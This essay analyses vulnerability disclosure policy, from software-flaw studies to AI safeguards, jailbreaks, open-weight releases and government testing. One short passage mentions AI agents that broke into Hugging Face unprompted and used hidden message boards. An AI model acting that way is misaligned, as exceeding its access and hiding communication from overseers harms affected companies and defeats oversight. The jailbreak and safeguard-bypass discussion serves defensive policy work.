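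Suppose that examining a closed system costs $10,000 and gives anyone a 50% chance of finding a flaw. A criminal who could sell the flaw for $100,000 expects to gain $40,000 and will look. An honest researcher who would get a $5,000 reward expects to lose $7,500 and will not. If the system were free to examine, both would have a reason to look, and the researcher might find the flaw first.

Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in equilibrium, where no hacker would do better by choosing another target. They think the number of hackers required is realistic, because if an average of five examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

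The result depends on some honest hackers being able to examine open systems at no cost, which can happen when they find flaws by accident. It is not guaranteed to hold if everyone faces even a small cost, although Park and Park believe open systems would still be safer in practice. It would also be less convincing if malicious hackers were much more skilled than honest ones.

In the model, a company can be "open" by revealing how its system works, by promising not to sue honest researchers, or by paying them for reports. The model does not cover what happens when someone publishes a flaw before a fix exists. The result is therefore a better argument for safe harbours and access for testers than for full disclosure.

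## What happened after software flaws were disclosed

Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured how fast developers fix flaws in ordinary software, how much attacks increase after a flaw is published, and how often attackers already knew about the flaw. None of the researchers could choose at random which flaws to publish, so the flaws they compared may have differed in other ways. For example, someone might publish a flaw immediately because the developer ignored her emails, and that developer would probably have been slow to fix it anyway.

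### Whether publication speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a developer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated a similar increase of 137%, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. That is less than the 50 days assumed in the break-even calculation, which makes full disclosure harder to justify.

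The 2006 version drew on records from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. Developers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues suggest this was because the centre communicated better with developers and gave them useful analysis. If so, a competent coordinator can speed up fixes without publishing anything early.

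The effect of publicity is less certain than these estimates suggest. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted data from the same group of researchers, contrasted the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patching with a plot of how long flaws went unpatched. A simple plot can mislead if people tend to publish the flaws that are hardest to fix. A statistical model can adjust for some differences between published and unpublished flaws, but the result depends on whether it includes the right ones.

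Bai and Wu, in *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research*, examined the 100 most recent catalogued flaws in Linux, the open-source operating system. People had reported all of them publicly before anyone fixed them, although Linux has a private channel for security reports. In a larger set of 1,818 memory errors, a type of bug that is often a security risk, about 8% stayed unfixed for more than a month after the public report.

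Bai and Wu call their results preliminary, and they did not check whether attackers used the reports. They mention an earlier study that found the opposite pattern in Apache's web server software, where developers fixed most flaws before disclosure. Results from one project may therefore not hold for another.

### Whether publication attracts attacks

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on 14 honeypots (decoy computers with no legitimate users). They chose 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and looked for attempts to exploit them during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328.

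Researchers measured how attacks on each flaw changed after publication and subtracted the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret. On average, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which reveals it, added 0.25, though that increase could be due to chance.

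The study is reasonable evidence that publication attracts some attacks, but its 0.74 figure is a poor estimate of how many. The figure is the average of eight comparisons between one period and the next. The first three gave increases of 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87, each with a margin of error so large that chance could explain it, while the last five averaged slightly below zero. Another analysis of the same data put the increase at only 0.11 attacks a day.

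Arora, Nandkumar and Telang also found that patches may help attackers. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. They infer that attackers learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw.

Honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, two professors of information systems, instead studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies. In a 2015 paper, which they summarised in LSE Business Review, they reported that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells only the developer or security companies. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure.

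Ransbotham and Mitra think the attacks ended sooner because full disclosure also made defenders act faster, and attackers then moved on to other flaws. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better, but they warn that poorer or less sophisticated users may suffer more of the harm. A small clinic, for example, may have nobody to read a public warning that a large bank can react to within hours.

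The same number of attacks may do different amounts of damage. Most users are unprotected against an attack in the first week, but the same attack a year later will usually fail. Full disclosure could therefore lead to more successful break-ins even if the total number of attempts stayed the same. The alerts record only attempts, so they can't be used to check this.

Intrusion detection systems mostly raise alerts for attacks they have rules to recognise. If full disclosure helps security companies write those rules sooner, some attacks that seem to start earlier after full disclosure may only have been detected earlier. The same problem affects research on the release of working attack code.

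### When working attack code comes out first

A researcher can announce a flaw without publishing exploit code, which is a program that uses the flaw to break into a system. Exploit code becomes public before the patch about a third of the time, according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied these cases twice with Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* describes the first study, which combined records of fixes at several hundred organisations with data on when attacks were detected. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation happened 47 days earlier on average.

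The study also compared how quickly fixes and attacks spread over 15 months. When the patch came first, defenders were ahead for about eight of those months, but when the exploit code came first, attackers were ahead for about 12.

The article's author had long disapproved of researchers who released exploit code early, but he saw two possible explanations for the 47 days. The code might help attackers start sooner, or it might help security companies write detection rules that revealed attacks already under way 47 days sooner. The first study could not show which explanation was right.

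The second study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, tested both explanations using data from nearly 500 organisations. It found that exploitation began 98 days earlier when exploit code was released early. Organisations did not fix flaws any faster in those cases, and detection rules came out more slowly than when researchers and developers coordinated. These findings are fairly strong evidence against the idea that the code only made existing attacks visible.

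Flaws with public exploit code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as other flaws, and at six times as many organisations. Ed Bellis of Kenna said the research "should remove any doubt" that releasing the code early is harmful. But criminals and researchers probably both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and affect popular products, so some of the difference would exist even if nobody published code.

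Help Net Security reports other figures that also make the link look less direct. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of flaws, and 1.3% of flaws had both public code and evidence of attacks, so about four in five flaws with public code had no known attacks. About two-thirds of the exploitation observed inside organisations had no known public code behind it, although some kinds of attack don't need any.

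Kenna had a commercial interest in the result, since customers who worry about exploit code have more reason to buy software that tracks it. The increase from 47 days to 98 also shows how sensitive the estimate is to the data and method. A safer conclusion than either number is that early exploit code gives attackers a head start of weeks or months.

Attackers quickly use published exploit code. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports on honeypots that the security firm Trustwave set up to imitate five business products. Attackers began exploiting one flaw within six days of the code's release and another within 17 days. Three botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, sent 95% of the attacks, so a few operators can use one published program to launch many attacks.

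Defenders can sometimes protect themselves before they install a patch. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, recorded traffic sent to five million cloud addresses over two years and traced attacks on 63 newly published flaws. They assessed how often events happened in the right order, such as a fix being ready before the first attack, using a score called skill:

skill = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

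For example, if the fix came first for 80% of flaws and chance alone would give 50%, the skill would be 0.6. Coordinated disclosure did better than chance for the 63 flaws, but worse than it had in earlier research on Microsoft's products. By one measure, it was effective only 56% of the time.

The result looked much better when Pauley and colleagues counted attacks instead of flaws. Detection rules would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic, because most of it came after the rules were available. This assumes that organisations install new rules automatically, so those that wait would be less protected. They recommend telling the makers of detection systems about serious flaws before disclosing them publicly, since a new rule is quicker and safer to install than a software update.

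It also warns that even discussing how to fix a flaw can reveal it. In December 2021, people working on a fix for Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used program, discussed the fix publicly. Attacks began long before users got a formal warning.

### How often attackers already know

The break-even calculation depends heavily on p, the chance that attackers already know about a flaw. Attackers have good reason to hide what they know, so researchers have to estimate p indirectly.

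Bilge and Dumitraş (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched for attacks that began before the flaw was public. They used antivirus records that the owners of 11 million computers had agreed to share with the security company Symantec. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of them, this early use was previously unknown. The attacks went unnoticed for 312 days on average, and some for up to two and a half years.

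The number of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. So publication can inform many more attackers even when some already know about a flaw. The harm probably rises by much less, because attackers who know of a secret flaw may save it for valuable targets. But in the break-even calculation, a threefold rise in daily harm was enough to make coordinated disclosure better than full disclosure.

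The 18 flaws don't show how common secret attacks are, because Bilge and Dumitraş looked only for flaws that had been secretly attacked. Studies of rediscovery come closer to showing this by estimating how often two people independently find the same flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a private stockpile of about 200 exploits for unpatched flaws. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

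Herr, Schneier and Morris got a higher figure in *Taking Stock* (2017), which covered more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers and other popular software. They estimated that 15% to 20% were found at least twice within a year. About 20% of the flaws in the Android phone system were found again within 90 days.

The two estimates differ partly because they describe different flaws. The owners of a stockpile want exploits that will keep working, so they have reason to collect flaws that others are unlikely to find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so its estimate leaves out rediscoveries by criminals who kept quiet. Browsers and phones attract many researchers looking for rewards, so two researchers will more often report the same flaw. But those researchers are mostly honest, and a duplicate report doesn't prove that a criminal could have found the flaw too.

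A yearly rate also has to be converted to the length of a typical deadline. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, the chance of it within 90 days is:

RAND: 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

Herr and colleagues, upper estimate: 1 − (1 − 0.20)^(90/365) ≈ 5.4%

Even the Android figure of 20% is below the 44% at which full disclosure began to do better than coordinated disclosure. For an ordinary flaw with no sign of attacks, these studies therefore support private notice by a wide margin.

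The honeypot study suggests a higher figure. About 28% of the flaws that were still secret during some of the observations attracted attacks. But there were only a few dozen such flaws, and Arora, Nandkumar and Telang identified attacks by matching traffic to known patterns, some of which might also match attacks on older, similar flaws.

Figures based only on exploited flaws are higher still, but they leave out the flaws that attackers never use. In 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that attackers had struck on or before the day of publication in nearly 30% of cases. If attackers eventually exploit one flaw in 20 (an invented figure), that 30% is only 1.5% of all flaws. A tester who sees no attacks should therefore start from a low estimate of p, and raise it if many people are looking for flaws in the same system.

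### Thousands of flaws found by AI

All of these studies describe a period when people found most flaws slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports the flaws it finds to the people who maintain the code.

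Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. The May figures in this table come from The Decoder's account of an earlier version:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
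| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has stopped counting many reports that turned out to duplicate its other findings.

By May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 of the 23,019 possible flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of those reported flaws, or 6%. By November, they had patched 12%. Some press reports compared the 97 patches with all 23,019 possible flaws, which made maintainers look much slower than they were.

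The backlog still grew, from about 1,500 unpatched flaws to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The real backlog of dangerous flaws is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Other flaws are real but in code that an attacker can hardly reach, so maintainers may reasonably leave them unfixed. However, the backlog excludes flaws that have not been reported, and Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many that it or its partners have confirmed.

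More skilled staff would help at several stages. Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) identifies writing and installing patches as the two main bottlenecks. Even if an AI system writes the patch, someone has to check that it doesn't break anything else. Luta sells help with this work, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, but Anthropic's figures support its findings. Developers with enough staff can cope better. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release.

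The backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that some of the public money for testing might do more good if it paid maintainers to fix flaws that testers have already found.

To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic considers how many reports they already have and how severe the flaws are before contacting them. But some maintainers want more reports and have asked for findings that nobody has reviewed.

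### Deadlines under pressure

Anthropic has kept the software industry's usual deadlines for publishing flaws. According to its first Glasswing update, a finder normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The delay after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers learn the details. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, which make the real deadline harder to predict.

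Many flaws have probably remained unpatched for more than 90 days. By 2 November, every report sent by 22 May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 967 would have remained unpatched, minus any that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates. Publishing several hundred unfixed flaws would help attackers a great deal, but if Anthropic always waits for a patch, the deadline puts no pressure on anyone.

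A publication deadline works best when a developer could fix the flaw but would rather spend its time on something else. It does much less when the maintainer is an unpaid volunteer who already has a long backlog. In that case, publication exposes users without producing a faster fix.

AI may also make it riskier to wait. Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw. The chance of rediscovery was evidently low with older methods, but it could be much higher for anyone with a similar model. Luta Security notes that Anthropic expected such models to become publicly available within six to 18 months.

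The rediscovery rates from 2017 are probably too low for flaws that AI systems can find. If rediscovery is becoming more common, users are safer with shorter disclosure deadlines, but overloaded maintainers need longer ones. Having more people to write and check patches would ease this conflict, while changing the deadline would only move the harm from one group of users to another.

Anthropic also puts a hash of each finding in a public ledger, so that it can publish something about a flaw without helping attackers. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can practically recover the text from it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can compute their hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger. An independent tester could use the same method to prove that she had written up a flaw before the developer fixed it, as long as someone else recorded when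 the hash appeared.

### How soon attacks begin now

The newest figures suggest that attackers are getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that, in VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day they were published rose from 24% to nearly 30%. VulnCheck also found 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

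VulnCheck counts a flaw as published on the day its entry appears in the CVE catalogue. Its researcher Patrick Garrity told the magazine that some developers had announced flaws before the entries appeared. Attackers could have learned about those flaws from the announcements, so the share of flaws exploited before they were public is below 30%.

Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* cites a more dramatic figure, that attackers now exploit flaws seven days before disclosure on average. A few very early attacks can produce an average like this. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after disclosure and a tenth 160 days before it:

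(9 × 10 − 160)/10 = −7 days

The average attack date can fall a week before disclosure even when nine out of ten attacks came afterwards. For most users, the delay in installing a patch after its release may be a bigger danger. Luta Security cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with an exploited flaw. In the great majority of those cases, the victim had not installed an available patch.

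### Timing, exploit code and the speed of repair

The studies disagree about how much publication increases attacks, but they agree more on what makes it dangerous. Attackers benefit most when they get a working exploit while users have no patch, and much less from a bare announcement of a flaw that most users have already fixed. This supports coordinated disclosure and publishing findings separately from the details needed for an attack. It does not support permanent secrecy, since attackers exploited some secret flaws for years.

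The time organisations take to fix flaws varies between products by far more than any estimated effect of publicity. Cyentia Institute found that organisations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took more than 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP's business software. Releasing a patch 29 days sooner therefore helps little when an organisation takes two years to install it.

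The evidence is much less useful for choosing the best deadline, because nobody has assigned deadlines at random. A coordination centre could do so for less serious flaws, giving some developers 60 days and others 90, and then compare how soon patches arrived, how well they worked and how many attacks followed.

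## Whether the software record carries over to AI

Coordinated disclosure works for ordinary software largely because a patch ends the problem for everyone who installs it. A programmer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the old attack no longer works. Many flaws in AI models can't be repaired this way. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and its developer usually can't tell which of them make it give dangerous advice.

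Some developers admit that flaws in AI models can be hard to fix. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. OpenAI argued that problems in its models were a poor fit for bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google gave a similar reason for not rewarding people who get round a model's safeguards, writing that full prevention "may be completely infeasible". Both companies save money by taking this view, but they are probably right about many flaws.

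A developer can instead train the model further, filter requests and answers, ban suspicious accounts or withdraw a feature. Apart from withdrawing the feature, these remedies usually make a failure rarer but do not eliminate it.

### Repairs that only partly work

Whether a partial repair is good enough depends on who sets off the failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a repair cuts a safeguard's failure rate from 50% of attempts to 1%. If ordinary users run into the failure by accident, they will now do so 98% less often. But someone who deliberately tries 100 times, with the same independent chance each time, will succeed at least once with a probability of

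1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer bans an attacker after five attempts, his chance of success falls to about 5%. Noticing repeated attempts can therefore matter as much as the repair in preventing deliberate misuse.

A stronger repair may make the product less useful. Suppose a chatbot gets ten million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the rest would block 90 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. A developer might reasonably choose a weaker filter. GitHub, for example, accepts some low-risk flaws "as a security/usability trade-off", according to Piao and colleagues.

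Confirming that a repair worked also takes more work, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Five companies in the survey refused some reports because the problem was not reproducible. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that developers should check that a fix has not introduced new problems. For example, a model trained to refuse bad medical questions might begin to refuse good ones.

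Further training or a new filter may also stop the reported example but leave closely related ones. This weakens the usual rule that a tester can safely publish everything once a fix exists. In the earlier break-even calculation, p was the chance that attackers already knew about a flaw and h was the daily harm once they did. Suppose p is 0.1 and the developer takes 90 days to release a repair that removes 90% of the harm. It then needs another year to deal with the rest. The expected harm is:

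| Period | Details stay private | Tester publishes details after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before the repair | 9h | 9h |
| The following year | 3.65h | 36.5h |

Publishing the details after the repair would cause about four times as much harm as attackers did before it. Publication might also push the developer to finish sooner, but it would do less harm than publishing nothing only if it cut the remaining year to about five weeks. The tester can avoid most of this harm by reporting that the safeguard failed and the repair is incomplete, while withholding the operational detail for longer than is usual in software.

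### Shared weaknesses and downloaded copies

One weakness can affect many developers' models at once, but a tester can't assume that every similar model has it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that worked on one small model might fail on another from a separate training run using the same data recipe. The models tested had up to a billion parameters, and large commercial models may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to test each model before naming it as vulnerable or declaring it safe.

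Even a company that learns of a weakness in its product may be unable to repair it, because many companies build products on somebody else's model. A company that sells a chatbot to hospitals can add a filter, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use.

Open-weight models are even harder to fix, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a better version, and websites that host the old one can take it down, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it offline and share it.

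Old copies of ordinary software also survive, but they mainly endanger their own users, who have a reason to update. The same is true of an open model that gives bad medical advice, since an honest clinic will want the improved version. Misuse is different, because a criminal who runs an old model for its weak safeguards will not install a version with stronger safeguards.

No repair can reach a copy of the model that a criminal already has, which makes publication less useful but may also make it less harmful. Someone who holds the weights can modify the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, so a report that the safeguards are easy to bypass may be of little use to him. A report that the model has a previously unknown dangerous ability could still help him, because he could then look for that ability in his copy.

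### The advantage of hosted models

The developer of a closed model can protect every user within minutes by changing the model or its filters. Users don't have to install a patch, as they do with most software. This removes one of the main drawbacks of publishing a flaw after it is fixed.

The change may still have to reach several versions of the product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that one model family can include different versions and modes, which people use through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. If a report gives only the model's name, the developer may not be able to find the fault.

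This advantage is greatest when the problem is in the software around the model. In July 2025 the American testing centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

Fixes for ordinary software usually take much longer. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, includes a sample of 1,417 reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to release a fix. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser was faster, at 36 to 45 days in 2026.

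The comparison is biased in favor of AI developers because OpenAI chose which two cases to describe, and a government had just shown it how an attacker could take over a user's session. A fair comparison would need repair times for all the reports AI companies receive, including those they reject.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that publication changes AI products dates from 2017, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Their audit, Gender Shades, found that all three made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

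Gender Shades used a form of coordinated disclosure. The companies received a version of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017, and the results were published with the names 52 days later. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the private notice, two weeks after publication. Microsoft released its new version 189 days after the notice, and Face++ 190 days after.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between the groups on which each system did worst and best:

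| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points | 8.7% |

The named companies improved a lot, mostly on the group they had served worst. Amazon's system still misclassified 31% of women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because each company had to worry about falling behind the others.

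However, the follow-up was not a randomized experiment. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that police were using its system, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Nobody had measured either company in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast as the named companies, but from a worse start. The named companies also received private notice, a published test and bad press together, so the results can't show how much the publicity mattered.

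The repairs may have fixed less than they seemed to. Raji and Buolamwini warn that companies could have tuned their systems to this test. In 2019 the American standards institute examined 189 programs for a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, and better guesses about gender would not have prevented them.

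The follow-up is also a good reason to let outsiders check a repair. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

Later cases point the same way but add little. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's photo-cropping tool often favoured white faces over Black ones, which outside researchers and Twitter's own team then confirmed. The case involved only one company, so Twitter can't be compared with a rival that wasn't publicly named. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits by academics, journalists and others, concludes that academic audits tend to bring the most observable changes when they publicly name their targets and the press, activists or regulators take up the findings. But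 Gender Shades is one of its main examples, so the review is not independent support.

### Private reports by government testers

Public audits may look more effective than private ones simply because people can see them. *Can AI be Auditable?* points out that when an audit before release is thorough, the developer often fixes the problems before anyone else hears of them. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly described some of the private work of the British and American testing institutes.

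OpenAI said that the UK's AI Security Institute had been testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May. The two teams spoke about once a week, and the institute retested the safeguards after each round of changes. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters.

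According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Anyone looking for a general way around them would by then have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the account. As in the earlier example, this partial repair lowers the attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protect its Claude models. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but in one case it rebuilt part of its safeguards because patching the reported example would have left related weaknesses in place. A developer facing a short deadline might have chosen the quick patch.

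These accounts are reasonable evidence that private reports can lead to repairs without the threat of immediate publication. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the companies selected the examples and gave few dates. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and says both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It doesn't give failure rates before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the products became or whether the improvement lasted.

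The companies had also volunteered. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters that the American programme grew in May 2026 to include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. If testers don't get a model before release, their private reports can't lead to repairs before launch.

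### Flaws that developers refuse to hear about

Most people who find a flaw do not have weekly meetings with the developer. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies had no public channel for reporting flaws, and that only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws at all. They counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
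|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to hear about flaws that resemble ordinary security holes or threaten their own property. But discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies. That share may be too high, since they took the incidents from a database that relies heavily on press coverage. Even so, requiring testers to report privately and wait for a fix makes little sense when the developer has announced it will not treat the problem as a flaw. In that case, the tester should be able to publish a general finding after a short notice period.

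A company may fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention, as Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has done. Other companies may accept a report and do nothing. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which researchers reported the same weakness to several suppliers of language software, most of which did not fix it at the time.

The survey covers what companies promised, not how fast they acted, and Piao and colleagues leave the effect of different policies on repairs to future research. Developers' publications do not provide this information either. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports published with new models often mention outside testers only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Without records of when each flaw was reported, when it was repaired and a later retest, nobody can calculate an AI equivalent of the 96 to 119 days in software.

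Piao and colleagues, Raji and Buolamwini, and the two companies also did not measure how often attackers use published research on AI weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues remark that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. This might mean that attackers gain little from new research, or that they wait for somebody to simplify it. Longpre and colleagues say that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, so attackers may often know about a weakness before any tester reports it. None of this evidence tests Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction that publication would favour attackers more often in AI than in software.

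A government could start collecting the missing evidence cheaply, because developers already monitor their products for misuse. They could count attempts to use a particular weakness in the weeks before and after someone publishes it. An independent tester would need access to the same records, because a developer that dislikes publicity has a reason to emphasise any increase.

### Biased output

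The case for publishing findings is strongest when they concern biased output. If a face-recognition system makes more mistakes on some groups, an attacker usually gains little from knowing this, but police forces and shops that know can stop relying on the system before the developer fixes it. Gender Shades suggests, but does not prove, that naming companies also speeds up the fix.

A tester should therefore name the products and publish their error rates, after giving the developers a short time to check the figures. The tester has good reason to keep some test images private, so that developers can't tune their systems to them. Developers can also respond by removing a feature that doesn't work. In 2020 Google removed gender labels from its image-recognition service, on the grounds that gender can't be inferred from appearance alone.

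### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability may not be fixable, because the same skill can be useful. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them. The developer can restrict who uses the model or add safeguards, and others can prepare for similar models to spread.

Governments and companies can do most of this with the general result. For example, the British institute's report on Mythos Preview gave companies practical advice without describing how to carry out an attack. This reasoning favours publishing how capable a model is but withholding the methods that bring out the dangerous skill. The main risk is that criminals learn from the result which model to look for. That risk is small while the developer controls access, but larger for an open model, because the developer can't restrict copies that people already have. Testers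 can do much more good if they find the capability before the weights are released.

### Weak safeguards

When a tester finds weak safeguards, the better policy is to tell the developer privately first. Attackers can use published details immediately, repairs are often partial, and the institutes' work in 2025 shows that developers can improve their safeguards without publicity. A deadline for publication is still useful when a developer ignores reports, but once it passes, the tester should publish a general warning, not instructions for exploiting the weakness.

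If attackers are already exploiting a weakness in an AI model's safeguard, secrecy protects few people, and businesses that depend on the safeguard need a warning at once. The same applies when the developer of an open model can't update copies that have already been downloaded, because only the businesses using those copies can add protection.

### Misbehaving agents

When an agent causes harm without anyone telling it to, publishing the causes may not help an attacker. A criminal gains little from reading why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while other developers can use the findings to check whether their own agents use hidden message boards or respond to impossible tasks in the same way. This is a reason to publish the causes once the developer has contained the agents, even if it does not yet know how to train the behaviour away.

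An incident can also expose ordinary security holes, such as those the agents exploited in other companies' software. Coordinated disclosure works as well for these as for any other software flaw. Testers can publish the explanation of the agent's behaviour sooner if it leaves out how the agent got in.

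## Restricting open-weight releases as the alternative

Nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so some people would rather stop developers from publishing dangerous models in the first place. They would reject premise 5, that paying for testing and publishing the results does more good for its cost than restricting the release of open-weight models. Governments could restrict releases in several ways:

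| Form | What the rule requires | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | No developer may publish the weights of a model above a set level of ability, size or computing power | Every lawful release above the threshold |
| Licence | The developer needs official permission for each release | Releases that officials reject |
| Staged release | The developer gives a few people access, or offers a hosted service, before publishing the weights | An irreversible release before anyone has seen how people use the model |
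| Required tests | Someone tests the model before the developer publishes the weights | Untested releases, and dangerous ones only if a failed test blocks them |
| Export rule | The developer needs permission to provide the model or its weights to foreigners | Transfers to foreign users |

A government can combine these restrictions, for example by licensing only models that pass a test. But none of them removes existing copies of weights that have already been released, and a national rule does not bind developers in other countries.

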